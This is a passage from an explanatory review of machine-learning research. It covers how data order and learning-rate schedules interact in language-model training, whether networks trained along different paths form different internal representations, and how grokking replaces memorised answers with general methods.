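When weights are averaged, sorting the data adds about one point, but the gain over the best conventional recipe (shuffled data and late decay) is only 0.39 points. Luo and colleagues got a larger gain by combining averaged weights with a mild decay, to about a third of the peak learning rate, which raised the benchmark average by 1.64% over shuffled data with standard decay. Differences of half a point call for some caution, because under cosine decay the sorted data gave a better benchmark average but a worse loss on held-out text.

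*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) confirms the interaction with tighter controls, using over 250 runs. The main model had 630 million weights. It first trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or about 48% were mathematics. The runs in each comparison used the same total computation and the same amount of mathematics, and were compared by their final loss on mathematics.

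When the learning rate fell throughout this second stage, introducing the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text worked better than saving it for the end. When the rate stayed constant, saving it for the end worked better. The best results came from keeping the rate high after introducing the mathematics and lowering it only during the last 10% to 40% of the period that contained mathematics. This held in all 19 sets of runs that varied the timing, including some with a larger model of 3 billion weights. Anyone claiming that one order of data is better than another therefore needs to specify the learning-rate schedule. Zhang and Mohamed's team used a fixed learning rate, and their gains might have been smaller with a conventional decay.

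*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Adding more curated data during the last 10% of training gave the best benchmark score when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but slightly lowered the score under cosine decay. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes placing the same high-quality data in different tenths of training. The best tenth was the one whose data the finished model predicted best. When the learning rate dropped in steps, that tenth could come well before the end of training. Choosing the placement this way also improved a 3.9-billion-weight model trained on 900 billion tokens.

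### Why would good data work better late?

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, derived an answer for a simple linear model, in which low-quality data are examples with noisier labels. Ignoring constant factors, the expected error after training for a time T is

T^(−s) + η ∫ K(T − t) · σ²(t) / b(t) dt

The first term is what the model has yet to learn, and s is larger for easier tasks. The second term adds up the noise that remains from training. η is the learning rate, σ²(t) is the noise in the labels at time t, and b(t) is the batch size, the number of examples averaged in each step. K is the weight given to past noise, which shrinks as the noise gets older. With one typical setting, noise from 99 units of time ago counts a thousandth as much as current noise.

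If the batch size is constant, it is best to use the noisy data first and the clean data last, because training gradually erases the early noise. If the batch size instead follows a certain rising curve, the placement of the clean data makes no difference.

The researchers used the theory to design a mid-training schedule that reduces the batch size when the good data arrive, keeps it low for a while and raises it at the end. In a model with 15 billion weights, mid-trained on 108 billion tokens, average accuracy was 1.70 points higher than with late learning-rate decay and 2.98 points higher than with cosine decay. These gains come from changing how the model trains on good data, so they don't measure the effect of order.

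Nothing this linear model learns builds on anything else it learns. Late placement works because recent data have more influence, whereas Kumar's team give a very different reason for learning arithmetic before calculus. Recency could also explain Luo's results, since their test text resembled the data that the sorted model had seen most recently. Gains from putting the best data last are therefore weak evidence that later regularities build on earlier ones. The easy-to-hard warm-up fits that idea better, because its benefit survived a long period of shuffled training.

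### Curricula for small training sets

Order might matter more when data are scarce. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on amounts of text closer to what a child encounters, limits its standard tracks to 10 million or 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) concludes that the most consistent gains came from changes to the architecture, training objective, text preparation and training settings. A curriculum brought a significant improvement in one case.

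Some of the other successes would count as curricula under a broader definition that includes changing the training task while keeping the text the same. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the 2025 winner on standard language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and changed which words it hid during training.

### Can anyone put everything in order?

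Kumar and colleagues expect better curricula to help representations somewhat, but they don't expect a "silver bullet" because they doubt that anyone could order everything by hand.

A computer can score and sort billions of documents, so nobody has to do it by hand. Most of the language-model studies above ordered their data this way. Models can also produce the scores. *Level Up* (2026) measures difficulty with a series of models and takes the strength of each into account. Sorting problems by this measure gave better results than using the difficulty score from Wu's experiments.

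A curriculum can also adapt to the model as it trains. *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP* (2026) describes methods that measure difficulty by the model's current loss or confidence, so an example may count as hard early in training and easy later. Kumar's team think language models lack the ability to ignore what they aren't ready for, and these methods are a crude version of it. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) suggests reducing the variety of the data whenever a model stops improving on a task, because uneven data helped models get past such plateaus sooner.

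These replies address the amount of work involved but do not fully answer the original objection. A difficulty score ranks documents on a single scale, whereas arithmetic comes before calculus because calculus uses it. A plainly written calculus lesson may have a simpler vocabulary than a newspaper article. The difficulty ordering for *ZGCM-1* left out code and mathematics because word statistics did not reflect how much reasoning a text required. None of the scores described here measures whether one document is a prerequisite for another.

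### What performance cannot show

Almost all of these experiments measured loss or accuracy, so they don't directly test the claim about representations. When easy-first and hard-first training give the same accuracy, the networks' internal representations could be the same or as different as those of the two skull networks. A gain in accuracy is also ambiguous. A model that scores 1% higher after a curriculum might have learned one shared method for arithmetic, or it might have the same patchwork of methods as before and retain more from good examples because it saw them more recently.

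Early training can have lasting effects that ordinary tests don't detect. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models that learned from one language and then switched abruptly and permanently to another. Early exposure left lasting internal structure that could support later learning, even where the models had no measurable skill left in the first language.

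## Do networks trained along different paths end up with different representations?

They can, though controlled studies have found subtler differences than those between the two skull networks. When researchers hold accuracy equal and change only the order of learning, more of a network's internal activity represents what it learned first. Networks that differ in their random seed or in a detail of their architecture can also learn different methods for the same task. Yet large models trained on quite different data end up, to some extent, representing the same inputs as similar to each other. These findings don't settle whether a bad order causes fracture, because most studies compare patterns of activity, while fracture concerns what happens when a weight changes.

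### Two features learned in either order

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) ran the most direct test in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a four-layer network with 32 binary inputs to classify two statistically independent features, each through its own output. The easy feature was whether one particular input was on, and the hard feature was the parity of four other inputs. By the end of training, the network classified both perfectly on unseen examples.

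The researchers then measured how much of the activity in the last hidden layer each feature accounted for. They used linear regression to predict every unit's activation from the value of one feature, and calculated

share of variance = 1 − (squared error of the prediction) / (total squared activity, after subtracting the mean)

Suppose a layer has two units and represents an easy feature e and a hard feature h, each coded as +1 or −1. If one unit carries 3e and the other carries h, the total variance is 9 + 1 = 10, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the variance and the hard one for 10%. The output layer can still recover both features without error.

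In a follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that in networks that learned both features at once, the easy one accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. The gap kept widening after the networks had mastered the easy feature, especially while they were rapidly learning the hard one.

To separate the effects of order and difficulty, the team trained some networks on one feature until they had learned it, then added the other. Putting the easy feature first changed little, since networks learn it first anyway. Putting the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated the representations. Training order therefore led networks with the same accuracy to different representations, but it explained only part of the imbalance.

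Much of the rest came from the fact that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. It can build XOR as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and the intermediate units differ. To account for all such variants, the researchers repeated the regression with every on-off pattern of the relevant inputs (16 patterns for four inputs). The gap remained large in networks that had learned both features together, but it vanished or reversed slightly in networks that had learned the hard feature first.

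The swap was imperfect because no training schedule can make the easy feature entirely new to the network. A linear readout can recover it from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Swapping two equally hard features might show a larger effect of order.

The feature a network learns first usually dominates, but there are exceptions. Fully trained networks slightly favoured the hard feature when trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training. Residual networks, image classifiers with connections that skip layers, learned colour before shape but in one experiment represented shape more strongly. These were all small models trained on artificial data.

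### Does a larger share matter?

A feature's share of the variance does not directly measure fracture. When Lampinen and colleagues pushed a network's activity along the direction for the easy feature, they could flip the easy label on every test item without changing any hard labels. Pushing along the hard direction worked the same way, unless the push was extremely large. So at that layer, the two features were not entangled in Kumar's sense. The experiment shows that order affects representations, but not that a bad order produces a fractured, entangled representation.

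The share also changes under the harmless rescaling described earlier, since doubling a relu unit's activation quadruples its variance.

Even so, this imbalance, which accuracy doesn't reveal, can affect what a network learns next, as Kumar and colleagues would expect. The team trained new classifiers on the finished representations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. But the team compared easy and hard features, not early and late ones.

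The imbalance also distorts comparisons between networks. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how far apart each of two networks places every pair of inputs, then correlates the two lists of distances. In the example above, where the activity is (3e, h), an RSA on squared distances gives a similarity of 0.99 to a network that carries only e and 0.11 to one that carries only h, so the network appears to carry little besides e even though it also carries h.

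Similarly, two real networks that each computed parities looked less like each other than like one that computed only simple linear features. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What Shapes Feature Representations?*, had already found that networks trained on both easy and hard features look most like those that use only the easy ones, and that easy features produce more consistent representations from run to run. A high similarity score may therefore mean only that two networks share the easy parts of a task, and networks that compute the same thing can still score low.

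### Traces of order in a language model

In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for the effects of training order inside Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They took questions and answers about famous people and replaced each name with a random alias, so that the model could not use facts from its earlier training. They split the people into six groups and fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on one group after another, with five passes through each. Then they gave the model a type of question about each alias that had not appeared in the fine-tuning, such as what the alias means, and recorded the model's activations.

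The average activations for the six groups fell along a straight line in the order of training when projected onto a suitable plane. The researchers built one axis of that plane from the difference between the first and last groups, which would tend to separate those two, but axes built from most other pairs also put all six groups in the right order. A probe, a simple linear classifier applied to the activations, could distinguish the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, even for people it had not been trained on.

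The team then trained the model on all six groups mixed together for 30 more passes. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, or about 60% with more natural aliases and wording, and then stayed fairly level. The probe scored 50% on a control model trained only on mixed data. So the original order was still detectable after long training that treated every group alike. The researchers suggest that gradient descent puts little pressure on a model to remove a distinction that doesn't interfere with the training objective. Similarly, the two linear units discussed earlier kept responding to x because their effects cancelled.

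The mark mostly reflects how recently, and how much, the model trained on a group. Training on an old group again moved it to the "recent" end of the line, and giving a group 15 passes instead of 5 moved it further in that direction. Differences in activation size or model confidence did not fully explain the effect.

This is good evidence that training order affects activations, but weak evidence that it affects how they are organised. A plane through the main directions of variation among the six averages captured only 1.13% of the total variance in the activations. The facts were also unrelated, so they shared no regularity that a good order could have helped the model reuse. Knowing when one person was born doesn't help a model learn when another was, whereas calculus uses arithmetic.

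### The same sums by different methods

Networks that are equally accurate can also use different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. The networks used a cycle of 59 instead of 12.

Many of the networks placed the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock method adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

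The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers, inside the circle. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies in the direction of 15°. For 0 and 1, it lies in the same direction but further out, and for 5 and 8 it lies on the opposite side, at 195°. All pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on this line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line. Doubling either angle gives 30° again.

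The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums are different. With 59 numbers there are no exact opposites, but near-opposites cause a similar problem. The networks compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. In one Pizza network, accuracy was 32.8% with only one circle kept, 91.4% with three, and 100% with the complete network.

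Zhong and colleagues could tell the methods apart because a Pizza network is less confident when its two numbers are nearly opposite. A formula that includes this effect explained about 99% of the variation in one network's outputs, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

In these experiments, the method a network learned depended mainly on its architecture. Clock requires multiplying values, which the attention mechanism can do, while Pizza requires only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute. As the researchers increased the attention strength from zero, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, with wider networks switching at higher strengths. Only about a third of the successful one-layer networks used circles. These results show that networks can solve the same task by different methods, but not that the order of the data determines which method they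 learn.

How different the methods are also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that Clock and Pizza networks both use an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number by combining several pieces of partial information about it. Each cluster of neurons raises the scores of a set of possible answers, and the clusters' combined output determines which one the network gives. The two kinds of network thus share a general strategy but implement it differently. Kumar's argument is about the implementation, since two networks can follow the same strategy and still respond differently when a weight changes.

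### Different shortcuts behind similar scores

Differences between training runs can have practical consequences. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied copies of BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and differed only in a random seed, which set the order of the training data and the starting weights of the final classifying layer.

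"The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A model that only checks for shared words will accept both implications. Ordinary test data contain few examples where this check fails, so models that get them wrong can score about as well as models that get them right. The fine-tuned models came from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), which documented large differences on such examples between models with similar scores on ordinary test data.

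Juneja's team asked whether these differences were visible in the space of weights. Given two trained networks with weights θ_A and θ_B, they computed the loss at points on the straight line between them,

θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

If the loss stays low along the straight line between two networks' weights, the networks are linearly connected, and the researchers regard them as lying in the same basin. Models that relied on word overlap were connected to each other, as were models that did not, but a barrier of higher loss separated the two groups. Models trained to identify duplicate questions divided in a similar way.

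Two networks can work the same way and still have a barrier between them. For example, a network whose output is a·w·x computes x both when a = w = 1 and when a = w = −1, but halfway between those settings both weights are zero, so the output is always zero. Reordering hidden units can create barriers in the same way. Juneja's team tried to remove the barriers between their models by matching up the models' neurons, but the best match they found left every neuron where it was. They acknowledge that a better match could exist.

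Longer training did not generally bring the groups together. In the question-duplicate task, some models near the boundary drifted into the larger group, which generalised better, while those deep inside either group moved closer to its centre. Chance differences early in training can therefore have lasting effects. In the sentence task, models in the group that generalised better did not rely on word overlap, but they tended to rely on another shortcut, the grammatical phrases that the sentences shared.

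This experiment has two weaknesses as a test of learning order. The seed changed both the data order and the starting weights of the final layer, so either could be responsible for the result. The two groups also differed in their scores on ordinary test data, so their performance was only roughly equal. Juneja and colleagues note that most studies of image classifiers, by contrast, find that separate runs reach the same basin once the neurons have been matched.

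### The case for convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world. This convergence would be unlikely among large models built by different people from different data if training could lead almost anywhere. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows of real things, with images and text as two kinds of shadow.

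Their main measure is mutual nearest-neighbour agreement. For each item in a collection, each model has a list of the k other items whose representations are most similar to that item's. The score is the fraction of items that two models' lists share, averaged over the whole collection. If k is 10 and the lists share three items on average, the score is 0.3.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models with different architectures, training data and objectives. Those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while weaker models varied more. The paper also compared vision models given Wikipedia images with language models given the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more a caption's nearest neighbours in its representation matched those of the corresponding image in the vision models. Longer and more detailed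 captions increased the agreement.

Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Simplicity bias should also lead them towards the simplest representations that work.

The first reason helps reconcile the hypothesis with the skulls. A network that draws a single picture has only one task, which does little to constrain its representation, so the hypothesis gives no reason to expect two such networks to have similar representations. The appeal to simplicity is weaker, because a preference for simple *functions* doesn't favor either of two networks that compute the same function.

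Agreement between language and vision models was also modest, reaching only 0.16 out of a possible 1. This means the best pairs shared about 1.6 neighbours in ten. Chance agreement for ten neighbours among 1,024 items would be about 0.01 (10/1,023), so the result is well above chance but still far from a common representation. The paper leaves open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

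### How much of the convergence is real?

Later work has mostly challenged how similarity is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that large models can look alike simply because they are large. One popular score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares each model's full table of similarities between inputs. Even for two unrelated representations, the score rises as the number of units grows relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper models therefore have more chances to match by luck, since two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

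Their correction shuffles the inputs of one model, so that its image of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge, and recomputes the score many times. Let τ be a value that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.4 with τ = 0.3 becomes about 0.14. When a study reports the best match between layers, the shuffled versions must go through the same search.

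They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows the correlation between each score and the language model's capability.

| Score | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All similarities between inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape, after alignment | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which inputs are closest | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

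Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

That conclusion is in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for the use of a maximum score over layers can by itself remove a global trend, so whether the overall layout converges remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that neighbour lists record only which items are close, whereas CKA also depends on the sizes of the similarities. A difference between the two kinds of score therefore need not reflect a difference between local and global structure.

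*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tests the neighbour result on millions of items instead of 1,024. Vision and language models then agree less on a small, fixed number of neighbours, while agreement between models of the same kind stays stable. In a small collection, two models may both match a dog picture with the only other dog picture available. With thousands of dogs to choose from, a vision model might match by pose and a language model by what the caption mentions. Agreement holds steady if the number of neighbours grows with the collection, to 1% of the items. Images and text therefore seem to produce the same broad groupings but different fine distinctions.

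### Could converging networks share a fracture?

Two networks can be highly similar and both be fractured, because similarity compares networks and fracture is a fault within one. Two copies of the fractured Network B, which computes 2|x| from separate left and right halves, would score a perfect 1 on all of these measures.

The measures can sometimes detect the difference between a fractured network and a unified one. Network A responds identically to 2 and −2, so they are nearest neighbours. In Network B, the whole numbers closest to 2 are 1 and 3, and −2 is much further away. But suppose Network B had another layer, with a single unit that added its two halves. That unit's activity would equal |x| for every input, like the unit in Network A, although the symmetry would still depend on two separate weights. A study that reported only the best-matching layers would find perfect agreement.

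*Representation biases* gives the more extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which performs calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. The calculation is orderly even though the encrypted patterns look like noise, so activity alone can mislead in both directions.

Other measures test what a network can do with a representation. In model stitching, researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer and check whether the combination still works. But *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) cites networks that could be stitched together even though they relied on different visual cues, and calls their apparent similarity misleading. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) notes that different measures often give conflicting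 results for the same systems.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which similar representations must agree on the task of reconstructing the input. Agreement on that task guarantees agreement on every task derived from the input. But the standard only concerns what information is available in a layer, so it doesn't show whether one mechanism or several put it there.

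Convergence would still be evidence against some kinds of fracture. The ripples in the trained skull probably owe much to the network's random starting weights, so another run should produce different ones. If large models had many accidental faults of this kind, their representations should differ, so strong similarity would suggest that the faults were small. The earlier result on noise in the weights gives this optimistic reading some support. Braun and colleagues take that result to suggest that aligned representations reflect a shared computational advantage.

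Comparing models may not reveal faults that come from the data, however. If web text leads one model to learn separate arithmetic for calculus and for physics, it may well do the same to the next model. Both would then have the same fracture, so their representations would agree.

The convergence studies also vary the architecture, data and objective much more than the kind of path that interests Kumar's team. Nearly all the models learned by gradient descent from large, mixed datasets. Their agreement shows how similar the results of that procedure are, but not what a network would be like if it had learned its regularities one at a time, as the evolved skull's ancestors did.

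*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that alignment scores cannot establish what a representation is about, and that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need a more active, task-based analysis. To study fracture this way, researchers could take two models that score as highly similar, teach each one a correction to its arithmetic using only physics problems, and check how much of the correction carries over to calculus.

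## Can more data or longer training repair a fractured representation?

More data or longer training can sometimes repair a fractured representation, at least in small networks. A network that has memorised its training examples can, after much more training, develop a general method and lose most of what it memorised. Researchers call this grokking, and it is the best evidence for the view that a bad training path need not matter in the end. But in the best-studied case, the general method developed separately and replaced the memorised answers, which is different from two partial mechanisms merging into one. Grokking also happened there only when the amount of data and the training settings were suitable.

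### The hope that fragments will merge

Kumar and colleagues think more data is probably the biggest hope for removing fracture. For example, a network trained on a vast number of skulls might start to use the rule that skulls are symmetric. They call such a change "holistic unification" and leave open whether it would be gradual or sudden.

GPT-4 might be an example, since it no longer made a counting error that GPT-3 made. But GPT-4 may have kept separate counting mechanisms, like Network B's two weights, and seen enough examples to give the right answers anyway. To find out whether fragments ever merge, researchers have to look inside a network while its behaviour changes. They have done something close to this in studies of grokking.

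### Right answers a million steps later

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. One task was division modulo 97, in which x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y, with numbers wrapping around at 97. Modulo 7, for example, 3/5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which wraps around to 3. The table for 97 has 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn that 12 comes after 11 only from the entries.

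The network got almost all of its training entries right in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half of the entries until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly all of those right.

Longer training did not always work. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network failed to generalise within the allotted steps even when trained on 95% of the table. Networks also took longer to generalise with less data. On a task of combining permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the table in the training set, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose almost together.

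A memorised table is an extreme case of fracture, because the network stores thousands of answers separately although one rule covers them all. Grokking therefore shows that gradient descent can move away from a badly fractured solution even after the network gets the training answers right. This is surprising because, in the earlier model of arithmetic and calculus, the link between the two skills stayed at zero once no error remained.

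### A general method grows beside the memorised one

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network computes. The network was a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The finished network uses a version of the Clock method described earlier, which places numbers around a circle and adds their angles. It does this on several circles at once. On circle k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two numbers with the standard identity

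cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c a score that is close to a weighted sum of the terms

cos(w(a + b − c))

with one term per circle. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. A single circle separates the answers poorly: with k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high still gets 0.998. But with k = 35 the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so the two terms together give it about 0.01 and give the right answer 2. The network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Deleting any one of these frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%.

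Once Nanda's team knew which frequencies the network ended up using, they could look for them earlier in training. They measured how well the network did with only those frequencies, which tracks the general method, and how well it did on the training pairs without them, which tracks memorisation. They found that training fell into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Inside the network | Unseen pairs |
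|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Memorised answers form; the final frequencies play no part | Poor |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | The general method grows and gradually takes over the training pairs | Still poor |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | The memorised answers fade | Sudden improvement |

So the general method formed well before test performance improved. The sudden jump came when the memorised answers faded and stopped interfering.

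Sheppard and colleagues show a similar gradual build-up in a transformer that learned division modulo 97 with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The model fitted its training data in under 1,000 steps but generalised only at about step 79,000. Faint versions of its final, highly regular activation patterns were visible before then.

### Why do the memorised answers fade?

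In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute the change to competition under weight decay. The usual loss for such tasks keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in answers that are already right, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights while weight decay shrinks them. The mechanism that produces more confidence from the same total size of weights, which they call more efficient, grows at the expense of the other.

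Memorisation becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because the network has to store each new example. A general rule already covers new examples, so its efficiency stays the same. The rule should therefore be more efficient than memorisation above some critical dataset size. Grokking occurs when the rule is more efficient but slower to learn. Varma's team checked the premise by training networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. As the dataset grew, those networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, whereas networks that used the trigonometric method did not.

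The same pressure can reduce the fracture in the earlier arithmetic model, where the network that learned calculus first ended with a patch of c = 1 and a link of g = 0. Weak weight decay keeps shrinking the patch, which creates a small error, and the link grows to correct it. If training on arithmetic questions keeps the general skill at 1, the network settles where g² + c² is smallest while g + c remains about 1. That gives g = c = 0.5 whatever the order of learning, so the network that learned calculus first keeps half of its patch.

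Now suppose calculus has n topics, each with its own patch, and all of them can use the same link. The quantity to minimise becomes g² + nc², which gives

g = n/(n + 1) and c = 1/(n + 1)

With nine topics the link is 0.9 and each patch is 0.1. Raising the general skill by 0.2 raises the calculus outputs by 0.18, compared with 0.10 when there is one topic. Having more topics favours the shared mechanism because strengthening one link takes less change than strengthening nine patches. The model makes this easy, though, because the link exists from the start and only has to grow, whereas a real network might have to build it.

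Varma and colleagues also predicted that the process could run in reverse, which they call ungrokking. They took networks that generalised perfectly and continued training them on a small subset of the same data. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on unseen pairs fell to nearly zero, and the strength of the weight decay did not affect this threshold. This supports the optimist's view that the path matters little, since enough data let these networks recover from a bad start, but it also means that later training on too little data undid a good one.

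Varma's team acknowledge that their efficiency account is incomplete. Power's million-step run used no weight decay, and Sheppard and colleagues cite cases of grokking in which the weights were growing. Varma's team suggest that gradient descent itself may also tend toward efficient solutions, though more weakly than weight decay does.

### How particular are the conditions?

Kumar and colleagues object that grokking may repair a representation only under particular settings, and the experiments largely support this. In Nanda and colleagues' standard setup, networks trained on 30–50% of the table grokked. With 60% or more they generalised immediately, and with 10% or 20% they did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. When the numbers wrapped around at 53 instead of 113, networks never generalised with the standard weight decay, but they did when it was five times as strong.

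The type of regularization also mattered. Replacing weight decay with moderate dropout still led to grokking, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never did. Power and colleagues found that the learning rate had to lie within a tenfold range.

However, grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and also eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI systems, they controlled it through the size of the starting weights. Some of the sensitivity is also harmless from the optimist's point of view, because a network with enough data to generalise at once has no long memorising phase to recover from. The worrying cases are those with too little data or the wrong kind of pressure.

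### What happens when memory fills up?

A limit on memory could force a model to generalise without any finely tuned settings. *How much can language models memorize?* divides what a model stores into unintended memorisation, which is information about its particular dataset, and information about the process that generated the data. It estimates, from models trained on data with nothing general to learn, that GPT-style models can hold about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, its largest model, with 1.5 billion weights, could hold about 5.4 billion bits, or 675 megabytes.

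Researchers trained hundreds of language models on datasets of increasing size. The models memorised until their capacity was full. With more data, unintended memorisation fell and the models began to generalise. This shift from memorisation to generalisation resembles grokking, but it comes from adding data rather than training longer on the same examples.

A network can grok without filling its memory. The network in Power's division experiment had about 400,000 weights outside its symbol tables, enough to store 1.4 million bits at 3.6 bits per weight. Its training answers contained only about 31,000 bits. The network had room to memorise them many times over, but it still eventually generalised.

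Nor does having enough room mean that a network will memorise first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found small transformers that generalised at once on modular division although they had more than enough capacity to store the answers. They explain this as a race between memorising and generalising. To time the first, they trained the same networks on random answers with an equal amount of information, and found that

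epochs to memorise ≈ 12.07 · e^(11.1f)

where f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. A network that the data would half fill needs about 3,100 epochs, while one that they would fill to a tenth needs about 37. Larger networks therefore memorise a given dataset much sooner. Consistent grokking began at around the size where memorising became as fast as generalising, although the match was not exact.

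The fitted curves also predicted that no size of network would grok consistently for primes above about 168, which have larger tables. At 197 and 199, no network size tested showed a delay in all ten runs. In this setting, an early memorising phase becomes more likely with a larger model but less likely with a larger dataset, so optimists who propose "scale" as a remedy need to distinguish between the two.

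Language models usually see most of their training text only once, which makes classic grokking less likely in pre-training. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on five-digit addition, with new problems at every step. It improved in several sudden stages, but equally on training and test problems, so it had nothing to unlearn. When they limited the training data to 700 problems, the model grokked. Sudden progress in a language model therefore does not by itself show that the model has repaired a fractured representation.

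Other evidence from language models is less direct. *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* (Conklin et al., 2026) treats training as compression that discards some information, and finds that how close a model comes to optimal compression predicts its benchmark results, even across model families. This links representation to performance but, as with the skull, the most compressed representation is not always the best.

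It would be hard to measure unification directly in a language model with Nanda's method, because researchers have to know the finished mechanism before they can trace it back through training. Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of measure most completely.

### Replacing is not merging

Nanda's network developed its general method as a second solution, not by combining memorised sums. The frequencies this method relies on played no part in the network's answers during the memorisation phase. The memorised solution faded after the general one had grown. This might be good enough for the optimist, because a network that replaces its fragments with one mechanism is as unified as one that merges them.

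But a patch of working arithmetic is harder to displace than a table of memorised answers. A memorised table has to grow with every new example, whereas makeshift arithmetic that works throughout calculus covers the next calculus problem without growing. By the efficiency argument, further calculus problems then add no pressure to replace it. In the model with nine patches, the pressure came from the number of topics, not the number of examples within each. More data of the same kind may therefore not repair such a fracture.

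Varma and colleagues say their explanation of the sharp transition depends on there being no mechanisms between pure memorisation and full generalisation, but a fractured representation consists largely of such intermediate mechanisms. In realistic settings, they expect many mechanisms with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds. Of their 200 runs near the critical dataset size, at least six ended with only partial generalisation, and many others paused at middling accuracy before improving further. They speculate that each rise in accuracy came from a new, more efficient general mechanism. If so, repair can happen through several successive replacements of one mechanism by another.

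Even the grokked network is not fully unified. Of its 512 hidden units, 433 respond mainly to a single frequency, so mostly separate groups of units work on each sum. These groups are not redundant, because every sum uses all five frequencies and removing any one of them makes the network perform much worse. Runs from other random starting weights settled on different frequencies, so the representation still depends partly on the training path even when the method is the same.

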